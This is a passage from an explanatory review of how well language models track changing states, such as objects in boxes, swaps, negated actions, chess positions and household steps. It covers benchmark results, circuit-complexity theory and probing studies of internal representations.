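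The 410-million figure holds only for the choice format. On open recall, the Pythia models did no better than chance. OLMo 2 models trained to answer questions scored 55.3% at 1 billion parameters, 65.6% at 13 billion and 93.5% at 32 billion. People averaged 75.3%, but their average excludes the level 5 stories, so the comparison somewhat disadvantages the models.

Drożdż and Heilbron argue that small models track the objects but can't yet use that information to answer questions. In support, they found that training OLMo 2 to answer questions raised its open-recall scores by up to 52.4 points without improving its scores on choosing between continuations. This is plausible, but the choice format may also overstate how well small models track objects. In some of the published examples, the wrong continuation names a place that never occurs in the story, so a model could reject it without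 tracking the object.

The models did not seem to rely on knowing where objects usually belong. Their accuracy changed by at most three points when the stories used invented words, such as "wawed", or unlikely events, such as people putting a volcano in a drawer.

The human scores come from people reading under time pressure, while a model can refer back to any word of the story as it answers. The results therefore support the claim that large models outperform hurried readers, but they don't show how people would do with time to check.

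### Where is the map, or what is in the box?

Pythia 410M, trained mostly on ordinary text, matched people on the stories, while the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 failed the boxes test. The tests differ in several ways that could explain these results.

| | Boxes | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Things to follow | seven boxes with up to three objects each | one to four objects in one to four places |
| Question | What does this box contain? | Where is this object? |
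| Answer | a complete list | one word, or a choice of two continuations |
| Chance of guessing right | low | about 25% on open recall, 50% on the choice |

Differences in guessing rates alone make the scores hard to compare. Even someone guessing who knew that only three particular objects could be in a box would have eight possible lists to choose from, including the empty one.

Whether a model is asked about an object or a box may matter even more. In all eleven open-recall examples that Drożdż and Heilbron print, the last sentence to mention the object also gives its final place. A model can answer by finding that sentence, just as it can find the one sentence in the supper example about switching on the right burner. The same shortcut would work for the map in the boxes example, because the sentence about its move mentions Box 2.

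The shortcut fails when the question is what Box 2 contains, as in the example with the peach, the watch and the apple. Moving the map is a set update for the map's location but a relative update for the contents of Box 2. A planner needs both kinds of answer. It needs the pan's location before the robot can fetch the pan, and the pan's contents before the robot tips them out.

Both studies may therefore be right about what they measured. Drożdż and Heilbron suggest that training on code may matter mainly for texts that resemble programs, such as the boxes test. They can't confirm this, because the training data for Pythia and OLMo 2 also included some code.

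### Ten changes, with and without written reasoning

The tests by Rezaee and colleagues have only a few things to track but up to ten changes. In the two swapping tasks, people trade objects or places in a line. Another task has three rooms and five switches, and pressing a switch might turn the light on in room A and off in room B. The researchers ran 50 sequences per task and recorded accuracy after each change, both with and without telling the model to write out its reasoning.

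| Accuracy after ten changes, without → with the instruction | Places in a line | Objects in hands | Lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 53% → 47% | 38% → 36% | 45% → 53% |
| Mixtral | 40% → 41% | 42% → 38% | 41% → 78% |
| Llama 3 70B | 52% → 84% | 24% → 62% | 68% → 98% |
| GPT-4o | 100% → 96% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 98% |

With only 50 sequences, differences of a few points mean little, but the gains for Llama 3 70B are much larger. A model that writes down who holds what after each swap only has to apply one change at a time. Writing this down doesn't help a model that gets the individual steps wrong, which may be why GPT-3.5 gained nothing on the swaps.

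GPT-4o scored at least 90% on every task, regardless of the number of changes. However, it often wrote out its steps even when not instructed to, and its answers grew longer with more changes, almost as much as they did with the instruction. Its scores without the instruction are therefore weak evidence that it can track ten changes without writing anything down.

Rezaee and colleagues also ran into the problem of copying. The models did no worse with five people in the line than with three, likely because the swaps more often left the two people in the question in their starting order. When the researchers asked only about pairs whose order had changed, accuracy fell most for the models that did well on short sequences but poorly on long ones.

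In another variant, people moved a given number of places instead of swapping, and the models did better, even though they now had to do arithmetic. In their written answers, the models added up all of one person's moves, as in 5 + 3 − 2 = 6, without following anyone else, which may explain the improvement. That doesn't work with swaps, because where a person ends up depends on where the other person was standing.

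### Things that did not happen

All the tests so far describe only changes that happen. In everyday language, people also mention actions that didn't happen, as in "she didn't turn the burner off". The burner's state should then stay the same, but a model that responds mainly to the words "burner" and "off" may still treat the burner as off.

Sar, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Constraint State Tracking with Negation*, built a test of about 100,000 questions around such cases. In a typical question, Emma picks up a book and later does not place it on the shelf, so she still has it. The scenarios cover twelve settings, including offices, homes and hospitals, and five levels of difficulty. Level 1 has two people, three objects and three to five actions, all of which happen. Level 5 has up to eight people, ten objects and 25 actions, about 40% of which don't happen, and also requires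 tracking positions on a grid.

GPT-4o scored highest of fourteen models, with 59.3% overall. Its score fell from 78.4% at level 1 to 34.7% at level 5. Fifteen students, who had a tutorial and no time limit, averaged 94.3% overall and 86.7% at level 5.

Sar and colleagues isolated the effect of negation by comparing scenarios that were identical except for the negated actions. GPT-4o scored 72.4% without the negated actions and 49.3% with them. All five models in this comparison lost between 23 and 24 percentage points, or about a third of their accuracy. The paper's abstract gives a range of 23 to 32%, which seems to mix the loss in points with the relative loss. In 47% of the 500 errors they examined by hand, the model had treated a negated action as if it had happened. Prompting models to leave the state unchanged after words such as "does not" raised average accuracy on negation from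 42.3% to only 49.8%.

Something other than tracking may be lowering these scores, such as the requirement that answers match the key exactly. GPT-4o was almost perfect on Rezaee and colleagues' ten-step sequences, yet it got more than a fifth of the level 1 questions wrong, although they involve few actions and no negation. In one printed example, Emma starts at position (5, 5) and makes no move, but the key gives her position as (5, 7), which may only be a misprint. The drop caused by negation is more trustworthy than the overall scores, since most such problems would affect both halves of a matched pair.

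In *PRAGWORLD*, Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice small wording changes in conversations. For example, one speaker might ask whether the other left oranges in the garage and be told that it was watermelons. Swapping the two fruits can reverse the answer to a yes-or-no question about the oranges. The researchers used seven kinds of alteration, including negation, changing a quantity, and replacing "and" with "or". They wrote 500 test items by hand and produced another 2,114 partly automatically.

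A model counts as robustly accurate on a conversation only if it answers correctly for the original and every altered version. Phi-3.5-mini and Llama 3.1 8B tied for the best score on the handwritten set, at 49.0%, and GPT-3.5 had the best score on the other set, at 67.2%. The measure is strict because a model that was right 75% of the time, with its errors spread at random, would get all five versions of a conversation right only 24% of the time. On single altered conversations in the handwritten set, Phi-3.5-mini and Llama 3.1 8B both scored more than 70%.

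Many of the errors also have little to do with tracking. GPT-3.5 leaned heavily towards answering "no". It was right on 93.7% of the handwritten questions whose answer was "no", but on only 52.7% of those whose answer was "yes". Other questions depend on what a speaker implies, for example that "some grapefruits" means "not all".

Vashistha and colleagues also tested tracking more directly, with 364 questions about people and things at various points in 15 unaltered conversations. GPT-3.5 answered 86.0% correctly and Llama 3.1 8B answered 85.2%, while the smallest models did little better than guessing.

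### What to expect of current models

In May 2026, Tang and colleagues described language models' ability on the boxes test as "non-trivial (but still limited)", based on the results from 2023 and 2024. GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter models in the story test also date from 2024, and they already made few mistakes when a text stated every change and involved only a handful of things. The leading models of late 2026 are much stronger, so they very probably handle such sequences reliably, especially when they write out their reasoning.

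It is less clear how newer models handle negation. Sar and colleagues tested only models from 2024 or earlier, and Vashistha and colleagues used only GPT-3.5 and open models of up to 16 billion parameters. Newer models may have overcome much of the problem, but these older results can't show whether they have.

Apart from the light switches, these tests mostly cover where things are and who has them. A model that can follow a coin from a drawer to a basket may still be wrong about whether a pot is hot. If a current model loses track of a kitchen procedure, the cause is more likely to be changes the text leaves out, changes that are harder to follow than a move, or the length of the procedure than a few clearly stated moves.

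## Which kinds of change are hard to track

Even when a text states every change, relative and swap updates are harder to follow than set updates, because their results depend on the old state. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* sorts updates into four levels of difficulty and introduces StateBench, a benchmark that tests models at each level.

### Four levels, worked by hand

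The paper names its levels with terms from algebra and illustrates them with computer programs, in which x and y are variables (named places that hold a value).

| Kind of update | The paper's term | In a program |
|---|---|---|
| Write-once | r-trivial | x is 4 and can never change again |
| Set | aperiodic | x becomes 4, and later becomes 2 |
| Relative | soluble | x becomes x + 5 |
| Swap | general finite | x and y exchange values |

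Each level includes the ones above it in the table, so a problem at the swap level may also contain set updates.

Cracking an egg can't be undone. Suppose someone takes an egg from the fridge, cracks it, whisks it and pours it into a pan. Nothing after the second step can make the egg whole again, so one mention of the cracking, anywhere in the text, is enough to establish that the egg is no longer whole at the end.

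Suppose a burner is off and someone makes four set updates, turning it on, off, on and then off again. A reader who missed the first three would still know that the burner ends up off, and so would a reader who wrongly thought it had started on.

Suppose a burner has a single button that turns it on if it is off and off if it is on. It starts off, and three presses turn it on, off and on again. A reader who missed one press or had the starting state wrong would think it was off. The reader has to count every press, though the order doesn't matter because the presses are all alike.

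With swaps, the order matters too:

| | Jar A | Jar B | Jar C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | salt | sugar | flour |
| Swap A and B | sugar | salt | flour |
| Swap B and C | sugar | flour | salt |
| Swap A and B | flour | sugar | salt |

The salt ends up in jar C. A reader who missed the first swap would look for it in jar B. If the same three swaps happened in a different order, with A and B swapped twice before B and C, the salt would end up in jar A.

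Set updates remove earlier mistakes about an object's state. If the transition function T(old state, action) gives the new state, then T(on, "turn off") and T(off, "turn off") are both "off", so a model that has the old state wrong can still get the new one right. But T(on, "press") is "off" and T(off, "press") is "on", so a mistake about the old state becomes a mistake about the new one. Swaps also carry mistakes forward.

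StateBench measured how much of the past matters in its test sequences by counting the steps at which changing a variable's value could alter the final answer. These steps made up 8% of the median sequence of write-once or set updates, and about 75% of the median sequence of relative or swap updates. In samples of real code, the distribution of this share had peaks at both extremes, which suggests that the harder kinds of update are common in programs.

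### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Most current language models are transformers, which pass a text through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all the words at once, using attention, a weighted look-up, to bring in information from earlier words. A longer text increases the computation in each layer but doesn't add layers, so the number of steps the model can take one after another before it produces its next word stays the same.

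A change is easier to track when the model can look up the resulting state. Mozer and colleagues point out that transformers can reexamine their whole input, so they can often turn state tracking into retrieval. For example, if each update explicitly turns a burner on or off, a model can tell whether the burner is on by finding the latest update to it.

Counting button presses takes more than a look-up, but *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) shows that a single layer is enough in principle. Attention can add up all the presses at once, and the rest of the layer then computes whether the total is odd or even.

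Swaps can't be added up in this way, but a model still doesn't have to go through them one at a time. It can combine the first swap with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, then keep combining the results in pairs until a single rearrangement is left. For 1,024 swaps, this takes ten rounds. Liu and colleagues prove that transformers can use this method to track any system with a finite number of states, with a number of layers that grows with the logarithm of the sequence length. They also prove that a fixed number of layers is enough for the first three levels, however long the sequence is.

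Whether a fixed number of layers is also enough for swaps depends on an unsolved problem about circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, if they include gates that turn on when at least a certain number of their inputs are on. NC1 is a class of problems for which the number of layers may grow with the logarithm of the input length. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1. Most researchers believe that NC1 also contains problems outside TC0, but nobody has proved it.

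Earlier work showed that a transformer can solve only problems in TC0 in one pass. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) explains what this means for state tracking. Following arbitrary swaps among five objects is one of the hardest problems in NC1, meaning that if it were in TC0, everything else in NC1 would be too. So if TC0 and NC1 differ, which has not been proved, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can follow five objects through every possible sequence of swaps in one pass.

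Merrill and colleagues do not place Kim and Schuster's basic seven-box test, in which each move makes a fixed update to an object's location, in this hardest group. In their example of a hard problem, five people each have a coin. To follow "Alice and Carl trade coins", the reader has to know which coins the two hold.

The theory concerns sequences of any length, so it does not imply that a large model must fail after twenty swaps. Dozens of layers may be more than enough for a sequence that short.

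### What transformers learn

A transformer may not learn to solve a problem that it could solve in principle. Merrill and colleagues trained small networks on three kinds of sequence, each with 60 possible states. The first involved rearranging five objects. The second was addition that wraps around after 60, as minutes do on a clock. In the third, the order of the updates mattered, as it did in the first, but the problem was in TC0. The transformers needed more layers for longer sequences of the first kind, as the theory predicts, but they also needed more for the third. Either transformers can't express a fixed-depth solution to the third problem after all, or training has trouble finding one.

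Liu and colleagues found that transformers do learn the kind of shortcuts they describe, but that these often fail on sequences longer than those seen in training. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) work out which problems transformers should be able to generalize to longer inputs. These include all write-once problems but not the basic set update, a memory cell that holds the last value written to it.

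A real transformer's attention takes a weighted average in which every earlier sentence keeps some weight, whereas an idealised transformer can put all its attention on the most recent relevant sentence. As the text grows, thousands of old sentences about a burner can together outweigh the latest one. This is unlikely to matter in an ordinary recipe, but it means there is no guarantee that a transformer will track even set updates correctly at every length.

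### Networks that carry a memory forward

A recurrent neural network (RNN) processes one word at a time and updates a running memory, so each word adds a step of computation. In the experiment by Merrill and colleagues, a single recurrent layer learned all three kinds of sequence at every length they tested. But processing text word by word makes these networks slow to train.

State-space models, such as S4 and Mamba, were designed to keep the running memory without losing speed, but Merrill and colleagues proved that the common versions are limited to TC0, like transformers. These models multiply their old memory by a matrix at each word. In S4 the matrix is the same for every word, and in Mamba it only rescales each entry separately, so neither can swap two entries only when the text calls for it. However, *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (2024) proves that these models can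 handle set updates, which it describes as a failure case of transformers.

Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent design, shows what it takes to do better. Leaving out a factor that lets old content fade, it updates its memory S as follows:

S(new) = (I − β k kᵀ) S(old) + β k vᵀ

Here k selects where to write, v is the value to write, β sets how strongly to write it, and I is the identity matrix. When β = 0, the memory does not change. When β = 1 and k selects a single row, the first term erases that row and the second writes v into it, which is a set update.

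A swap needs β = 2. For a memory with two rows, setting k = (1, −1)/√2 and v = 0 then turns the expression in brackets into the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), which exchanges the two rows. With β = 1 and the same k, both rows would become the average of the two, and the difference between them would be lost. Versions of Gated DeltaNet that allow β up to 2 can in theory track updates at all four levels, while versions that limit β to 1 can handle all set updates and some relative ones.

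These advantages depend on the model seeing every change. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) presents rearrangement problems as code that occasionally prints the current values. Suitable linear RNNs, the family that includes Gated DeltaNet, did well on these problems, while transformers failed. But when some of the actions were hidden, linear RNNs could do worse than older, non-linear RNNs.

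### Why writing things down helps

A transformer that writes out its reasoning makes another pass for every word it writes, and each pass can start from the latest written state instead of the beginning of the procedure. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) describes each written word as "a kind of recurrent state". *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that with T written steps, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve, which includes tracking arbitrary swaps if T is large enough.

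The written reasoning has to grow with the problem. Writing out steps adds little power if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, but a lot if it grows in proportion to the length. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) notes that even for a single on/off button, the obvious written solution takes one step per press. *Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in leading reasoning models on three other tasks, such as deciding whether a path connects two points in a network. The amount the models wrote was roughly proportional to the size of the input, and they failed when they had too little room to write.

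### Up to 64,000 assignments

StateBench tests how far all this matters in practice. Its sequences have 2, 4, 8 or 16 variables and between 8 and 64,000 assignments. The researchers first generated a sequence of swaps mixed with set updates. They then made three easier versions by replacing the swaps:

- In the relative version, a variable increases by whatever amount gives it the value that the swap would have given it. The sums wrap around after a maximum.
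- In the set version, the text simply states the new value.
- In the write-once version, every assignment repeats the variable's original value.

The four versions have the same number of variables and assignments, so a difference in scores is more likely to reflect the kind of update.

The researchers trained small models of 275 million parameters on sequences of up to 256 assignments. The transformers learned write-once and set updates at those lengths, and the better of two designs stayed accurate on sequences up to about ten times longer. The transformers never fully learned swaps, even at the training lengths. Gated DeltaNet handled the first three levels perfectly up to 64,000 assignments. On swaps, the version with β up to 2 stayed accurate up to about ten times the training length, while the version limited to 1 got worse as soon as sequences exceeded the training length.

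That restricted version did better on relative updates than earlier theory had predicted. The researchers attribute this to rounding each result to a fixed number of digits, which can let the model alternate between two states forever, something it could not do with exact arithmetic.

They also tested four commercial models released in September 2026: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. All four did well on write-once and set updates. On relative updates and swaps, their accuracy fell as the sequences grew, reaching chance level between about 10,000 and 64,000 tokens (words or parts of words). StateBench uses roughly 15 to 25 tokens per assignment, so this is at least several hundred changes, far more than the eleven steps of the supper.

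In theory, the main boundary is between relative updates and swaps, because only swaps fall outside TC0. The commercial models lost accuracy on both, so for them the main boundary was between set updates and the harder kinds. Some of the errors on relative updates may be arithmetic mistakes, since those sequences require adding numbers that wrap around.

The wording of a problem can matter as much as its level. The researchers wrote every sequence in six formats, including program code, spreadsheet instructions, coloured status lights and people moving between rooms. One format places statements about "special magic numbers" among sentences from an unrelated essay. Small pretrained models were nearly perfect on write-once updates in that format but close to chance when the same sequences were about spreadsheet cells. Two 7-billion-parameter models, Olmo 3 and a partly recurrent version of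 it, were also sensitive to format. In their best format they got about 90% of the set updates right but were at chance on swaps at every length.

A test with coins suggests that swaps are harder to track than additions, even though both depend on earlier steps. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 tables with five piles of coins each. Each step adds a coin to a pile, removes one, or swaps two piles. When the researchers raised the share of swaps from 10% to 90%, scores on shorter inputs fell by as much as 50% across the four models they compared.

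The scoring probably accounts for some of this drop, because a model loses marks according to how many coins its answer is off by. Missing an addition puts the answer off by one coin, while missing a swap can put it off by dozens. In an early version of the test, additions and removals were equally likely, and repeating the starting counts was a very good guess. Yen and colleagues then made some piles tend to grow and others shrink.

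### Ten million games of chess

Chess is a more natural test, with agreed rules. *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL* (Walker and Lyons, 2026) trained models on 10 million human games to predict the exact state after every move. Each move is given only as two squares, such as d3 to c4, so the model has to track which piece was on d3. Merrill and colleagues had proved that tracking a chess game in this notation is as hard as tracking five objects through arbitrary swaps.

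A chess position also contains easier kinds of change. The right to castle, a special move of the king and a rook, is write-once because a player who loses it never gets it back. The turn alternates between the two players with each move. Walker and Lyons describe each position with 75 labels and count a prediction as correct only if all 75 are right.

One study compared a transformer with three recurrent networks, including Gated DeltaNet, at four sizes from about 3 to 43 million parameters. The recurrent networks did much better than the transformer at the two smallest sizes. At the largest size, all four models were right on more than 99.9% of positions from new human games.

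The models did worse when the players chose legal moves at random:

| Test, largest models | Positions exactly right |
|---|---|
| Human games | 99.95–99.99% |
| Random games, cut to the length of human games | 96.60–99.03% |
| Random games at full length | 61% to about 80% |

The rules were the same in all three tests, so part of the success on human games must have come from familiarity with how people play. Game length also matters. Gated DeltaNet came second on the shortened random games (98.7%) but last on the full-length ones (61.2%).

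Recurrent designs that are more expressive in theory usually did better on the random games. Mamba-3 beat the less expressive Mamba-2 by 3 to 13 points on the shortened games, but the two models also had different numbers of parameters. In the only comparison with equal parameter counts, allowing β up to 2 in Gated DeltaNet helped at the three smaller model sizes and made almost no difference at the largest.

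These are small networks trained only on chess, so their scores can't be used to predict how well a language model tracks objects in a recipe, though familiarity probably has a similar effect. Most recipes end with the oven off, so a model could be right about the oven after an ordinary recipe without having followed the steps. A recipe with an unusual order of steps, or one in which the cook is interrupted, would be a better test.

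### Sorting household changes

None of these papers classifies household actions. The following classification is an inference from their definitions.

| Change | Kind of update | What the reader needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Crack an egg, peel a potato | write-once | that it happened |
| Turn the burner off, close the fridge, set the oven to 180 °C | set | the latest such step |
| Press a single power button, flip a pancake | relative | the starting state and the number of times |
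| Give another dose of medicine, add a cup of water | relative | the starting amount and every addition |
| Exchange the contents of two jars, swap two similar pots | swap | the starting arrangement and every exchange, in order |

One action can belong in two rows, depending on which attribute is tracked. Pouring soup from a pot into a bowl is a set update for the pot, which ends up empty, but a relative update for the bowl, which may already have had something in it.

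In written instructions, burners, doors and taps mostly change through set updates, as in the supper example. Current models do well on set updates in much longer sequences, so if a model wrongly reports that the right burner is off at the end of the supper example, the kind of change is probably not the cause.

Appliances with a single button are the main exception. "Press the power button" may switch a hob on or off, and someone who reads this halfway through a procedure can't tell which. Rewording it as "make sure the hob is off" turns it into a set update, although the reader then has to check the hob.

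### Knobs, doses and lookalike jars

A knob with several positions is hard to place in the table. "Turn the knob to 3" is a set update. "Turn it up one notch" is a relative update, because the result depends on where the knob was. Yet if the knob stops at both ends, it belongs to the same formal level as set updates. The paper's test for that level is whether repeating an update eventually has no further effect. If the positions run from 0 to 4, four one-notch turns up bring the knob to 4 from any starting position, and a fifth does nothing. A single on/off button fails this test because every press changes its state.

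Liu and colleagues studied the same problem as a marker on a line of positions with two ends, where each step is "move left if possible" or "move right if possible". They proved that two layers are enough for any number of positions. The model finds the last time the marker reached an end and adds up the moves since then. A knob that turns past its highest setting to "off" has no ends, so it belongs in the same group as the button.

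Counting doses of medicine is another awkward case. If the question is whether someone has had the maximum of four doses, the count only rises and can stop at four. It never returns to an earlier value, so the problem formally belongs to the write-once level. A carer still has to know about every dose, and missing one could be dangerous. If the limit applies to any 24-hour period, old doses also drop out of the count as time passes, without anyone doing anything.

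The knob and the doses show that the formal levels and the household table have different uses. The levels describe what kind of network could solve a problem at every length. For a household robot, it is usually more useful to know which earlier steps it must have recorded correctly, which the division into set, relative and swap updates shows directly. StateBench's relative updates use sums that wrap around, so its results for them are only indirect evidence about cups of water or doses, whose totals do not wrap around.

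Exchanged containers are often easier to track than the name of their level suggests. Two jars have only two possible arrangements, so tracking repeated swaps is the same problem as tracking presses of an on/off button. Swaps among three or four jars also stay within the third level. The hardest level begins at five identical jars, which few households would shuffle. Models can still make errors with fewer objects. GPT-3.5 did no better than guessing after three trades among three people.

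Some set updates still depend on an earlier state. In StateBench's stories about people in rooms, "Alice enters the canteen" gives her location outright, while "Alice moves to Carol's current location" requires the reader to know where Carol is. Similarly, "Turn off the burner under the soup" gives the new value, but the reader must know where the soup is to tell which burner it applies to. If the soup and the sauce have swapped places, a planner that missed the swap will choose the wrong burner and record it as off while it is still lit.

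## How a model works out a state internally

A model that correctly reports that the right burner is on could have reached the answer in two ways. It may have updated a representation of the kitchen at every step, so that it already included the burner's state before the question came. Or it may have worked out the burner's state from the earlier steps only when asked. Scoring only the answers doesn't distinguish between the two. The difference matters for a planner, because a person who asks a robot for supper may never ask about the burner.

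A probe, like the one in the beaker study, can show that a model's internal activations contain a piece of information. Interventions give better evidence that the model uses that information. In an intervention, researchers change the activations and check whether the output changes too.

### Early signs of a running picture

The second half of the beaker study by Li and colleagues used TextWorld, a program that generates text adventures with chests, keys and doors. The probe labelled statements such as "the chest is open" as true, false or unknown. With T5, it labelled every statement about an entity or pair of entities correctly in 96.9% of cases, and every statement about the whole situation correctly in 53.8%. Always guessing the most common outcome for each entity would have scored 81.8% and 1.8%. Much of the information came from T5's general training on text. The probe got 38.9% of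 whole situations right when T5 had no extra training on the game, but at best 14.4% with networks trained only on the game.

Li and colleagues also tested the effect of changing T5's activations in the beaker task. They wrote two texts that began with the same beakers, one with an instruction to empty the first beaker and the other with an instruction to empty the second. In the activations for the first text, they replaced the part for the second beaker with the same part from the other text. Although neither text had described both beakers as empty, 75.4% of the instructions T5 wrote next made sense with both empty, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the unaltered texts. Each text contained only one instruction, so the result is weak evidence about tracking a series of changes.

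The evidence from BART and T5 is also hard to apply to current models. BART and T5 read a text in both directions, so their representations of the words that introduce a beaker can include information from later instructions, and the beaker probe looked at exactly those words. In most current language models, the representation of each word can depend only on that word and the ones before it. The representation of the sentence that first mentions a burner therefore can't include the burner's later state, and any updated record of that state would have to be stored later in the text.

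Better-known evidence comes from Othello, a board game in which placing a disc can flip the opponent's discs. A small transformer called OthelloGPT learned from 20 million sequences of moves, with no information about the rules or the board. According to *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, it became nearly perfect at predicting a legal next move. Its developers then used probes to recover the state of the board from the model's activations.

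Li, Cao and Cheung (2024), in *Do LLMs Build World Representations?*, point out that anyone who knows all the legal moves can work out most of the board from them. OthelloGPT needed nearly the whole board to predict the next move, so its success doesn't show that a model also tracks things its next step doesn't depend on, such as the right burner when the next step is serving the pasta. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, add that a model's implicit picture of a domain can be incoherent, and that such a model can do some tasks well but fail badly on slightly different ones.

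### When the probe does the tracking

A powerful probe can find a state that the model never worked out. Liu (2026) tested this in *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* with bAbI stories, in which people carry objects between rooms. Liu tried to read every object's location from the activations of Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) at the end of each sentence.

A linear probe got 42.0% of the locations right and never got a whole story right. Liu then built a decoder that estimates where each person is and who holds each object, and carries these estimates from sentence to sentence. It applies a fixed rule that a held object is wherever its holder is and any other object stays where it was. It got 98.1% of the locations right.

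Liu also gave the decoder only the raw representations of the words in each sentence, before Qwen had processed them, and it did just as well, at 98.5%. The decoder must have been doing the tracking itself, so its success isn't strong evidence that Qwen keeps track of the objects' states internally.

The linear probe's 42.0% is more informative about Qwen, because that probe uses input from one moment at a time and can't carry information forward. The result suggests that Qwen doesn't keep an easily readable list of object locations at the end of each sentence. The locations could still be stored there in a form that a linear probe can't read, or they could be stored at other words.

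### How a model ties a thing to its container

Even without any changes, a model has to remember which object goes with which box. Researchers call this binding. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied it with short texts that pair people with countries, for example by placing Alice in the French capital and Bob in the Thai one. They found that the model adds matching labels to the two members of each pair:

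person in pair k: f(person) + b(k)

country in pair k: g(country) + c(k)

Here f and g are the representations of the person and the country, and b(k) and c(k) are the matching labels. To say where Bob lives, the model looks for the country whose label matches Bob's.

If this is right, swapping the labels should make the model mix up the pairs. Feng and Steinhardt swapped the labels of the two countries in a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model, and its accuracy fell from at least 99% to 3% or less. When they also swapped the labels of the two people, so that the pairs matched again, accuracy returned to at least 97%. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect. The researchers found these labels in every sufficiently large Pythia and LLaMA model they tested, though the models used a different method for one kind of question.

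In 2024, Prakash and colleagues traced how a model uses this kind of information to answer a question about boxes. Tang and colleagues later examined the same process in Code Llama 13B. It depends on attention heads, the separate units within each layer that look up information from earlier words. Suppose the text says that the apple is in Box 0 and the peach is in Box 1, and ends with "Box 1 contains the":

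1. At the first mention of Box 1, heads in the early layers pick up the position of the peach, which is the second object in the list.
2. At the second mention of Box 1, heads in the middle layers look back to the first mention and copy that position.
3. At the final word, "the", other heads in the middle layers collect the position from the second mention.
4. Heads in the later layers find the object at that position and make "peach" a more likely next word.

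The last three steps can't begin until the question names Box 1.

*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. It found that position is a reliable guide to things mentioned near the beginning or end of a text but becomes unreliable in the middle, where the models compensate by using two other, more precise signals.

### Seven boxes and one question

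Tang and colleagues used a version of the seven-box test to study state changes, which none of the binding studies involved. They ran their experiments on Code Llama 13B and Llama 3.1 70B, and repeated some on smaller models.

They first asked whether the models track all seven boxes or only work out the contents of the one in the question. They trained two sets of linear probes on the activations at the final "the" of "Box 1 contains the". One set was trained to predict which box, if any, held each object, and the other to predict only whether each object was in Box 1.

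For objects that the text mentioned, the all-box probes in Code Llama were right less than 30% of the time, while the probes for Box 1 were right nearly 90% of the time. Guessing would be right about 12% and 50% of the time, respectively, so the all-box probes recovered some information, but far too little to reconstruct the boxes' contents. Llama 3.1 70B gave a similar result. The researchers also tried probing at the full stop after the last instruction, before the question had named a box, and the probes did no better.

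The 90% figure overstates how well the probes identified the contents of Box 1, because most objects are not in any given box and a probe can often be right by predicting that an object is absent. The probes found 63% of the objects that were in Box 1, and only 57% of the objects they predicted to be there actually were.

The model could instead keep a separate record of each box at the instruction that last changed it. Tang and colleagues looked for such records at the box number in each instruction. In Llama 3.1 70B, their probes found about half of the objects that should have been in the box, but only 15% of the probes' predictions were correct. The probes did worse in Code Llama.

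Once the model has identified the relevant box, it seems to collect that box's objects from all over the text in parallel, at the last word. If it applied the changes one at a time instead, the box's oldest state would appear in the early layers and newer states in later ones. The researchers trained probes to detect the box's earlier states and found no such order.

### A "removed" signal with no box attached

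Collecting objects in parallel works well when instructions only add things. To handle a removal, the model also has to leave something out, and Tang and colleagues found that its method for doing this is fragile.

Adding an instruction to remove an object made the model less likely to give that object as its answer, relative to the other objects in the text. The effect was largest when the instruction was about the box in the question, but it also appeared when the object was removed from a different box. This suggested that the model marks the object as removed without recording which box it came from.

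Using probes, the researchers could then read the signal at two words in "Remove the jar from Box 2", the object and the box number, and more accurately at the box number. Erasing the signal at the box number had no effect, but erasing it at "jar" made the model include the jar in its answer again. The model was therefore using the less clear signal, at "jar", which probes alone could not have shown.

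In the original boxes test, a model can ignore which box an object is removed from and still answer correctly, because there is only one object of each kind. Once the jar is removed from Box 2, no other box contains a jar. Tang and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail in three situations, and wrote 300 examples of each. The percentages show how often the model wrongly left out the object.

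| Situation | What happens | Question | Code Llama 13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The object isn't in the named box | The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. | What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
| Two objects have the same name | There are pills in Boxes 0 and 3. Remove the pill from Box 0. | What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
| The object returns | Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0. | What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

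Erasing the removal signal in the best single layer corrected between 59% and 74% of the failures in the first two situations, which supports the explanation. It corrected only 24% of Code Llama's failures in the third, where, as Tang and colleagues point out, the model also has to get the order of the two instructions right. Llama failed only about three times in that situation, which is too few to show much about whether the correction works.

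The first situation is a strange test, since nobody can remove a hat from a box that doesn't contain one. The second is closer to ordinary life. Most kitchens have several burners, and step 10 of the supper turns off the left one. A planner that attached "off" to "burner" in general would then lose track of the right burner, which is still lit. This is only an analogy, because Tang and colleagues didn't test on and off, and "left" and "right" give a model more information for telling the burners apart than it has for two identical pills. The larger model also failed much less often, especially when an object returned, so the problem may be smaller still in the best current models.

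### Models that do build up a state

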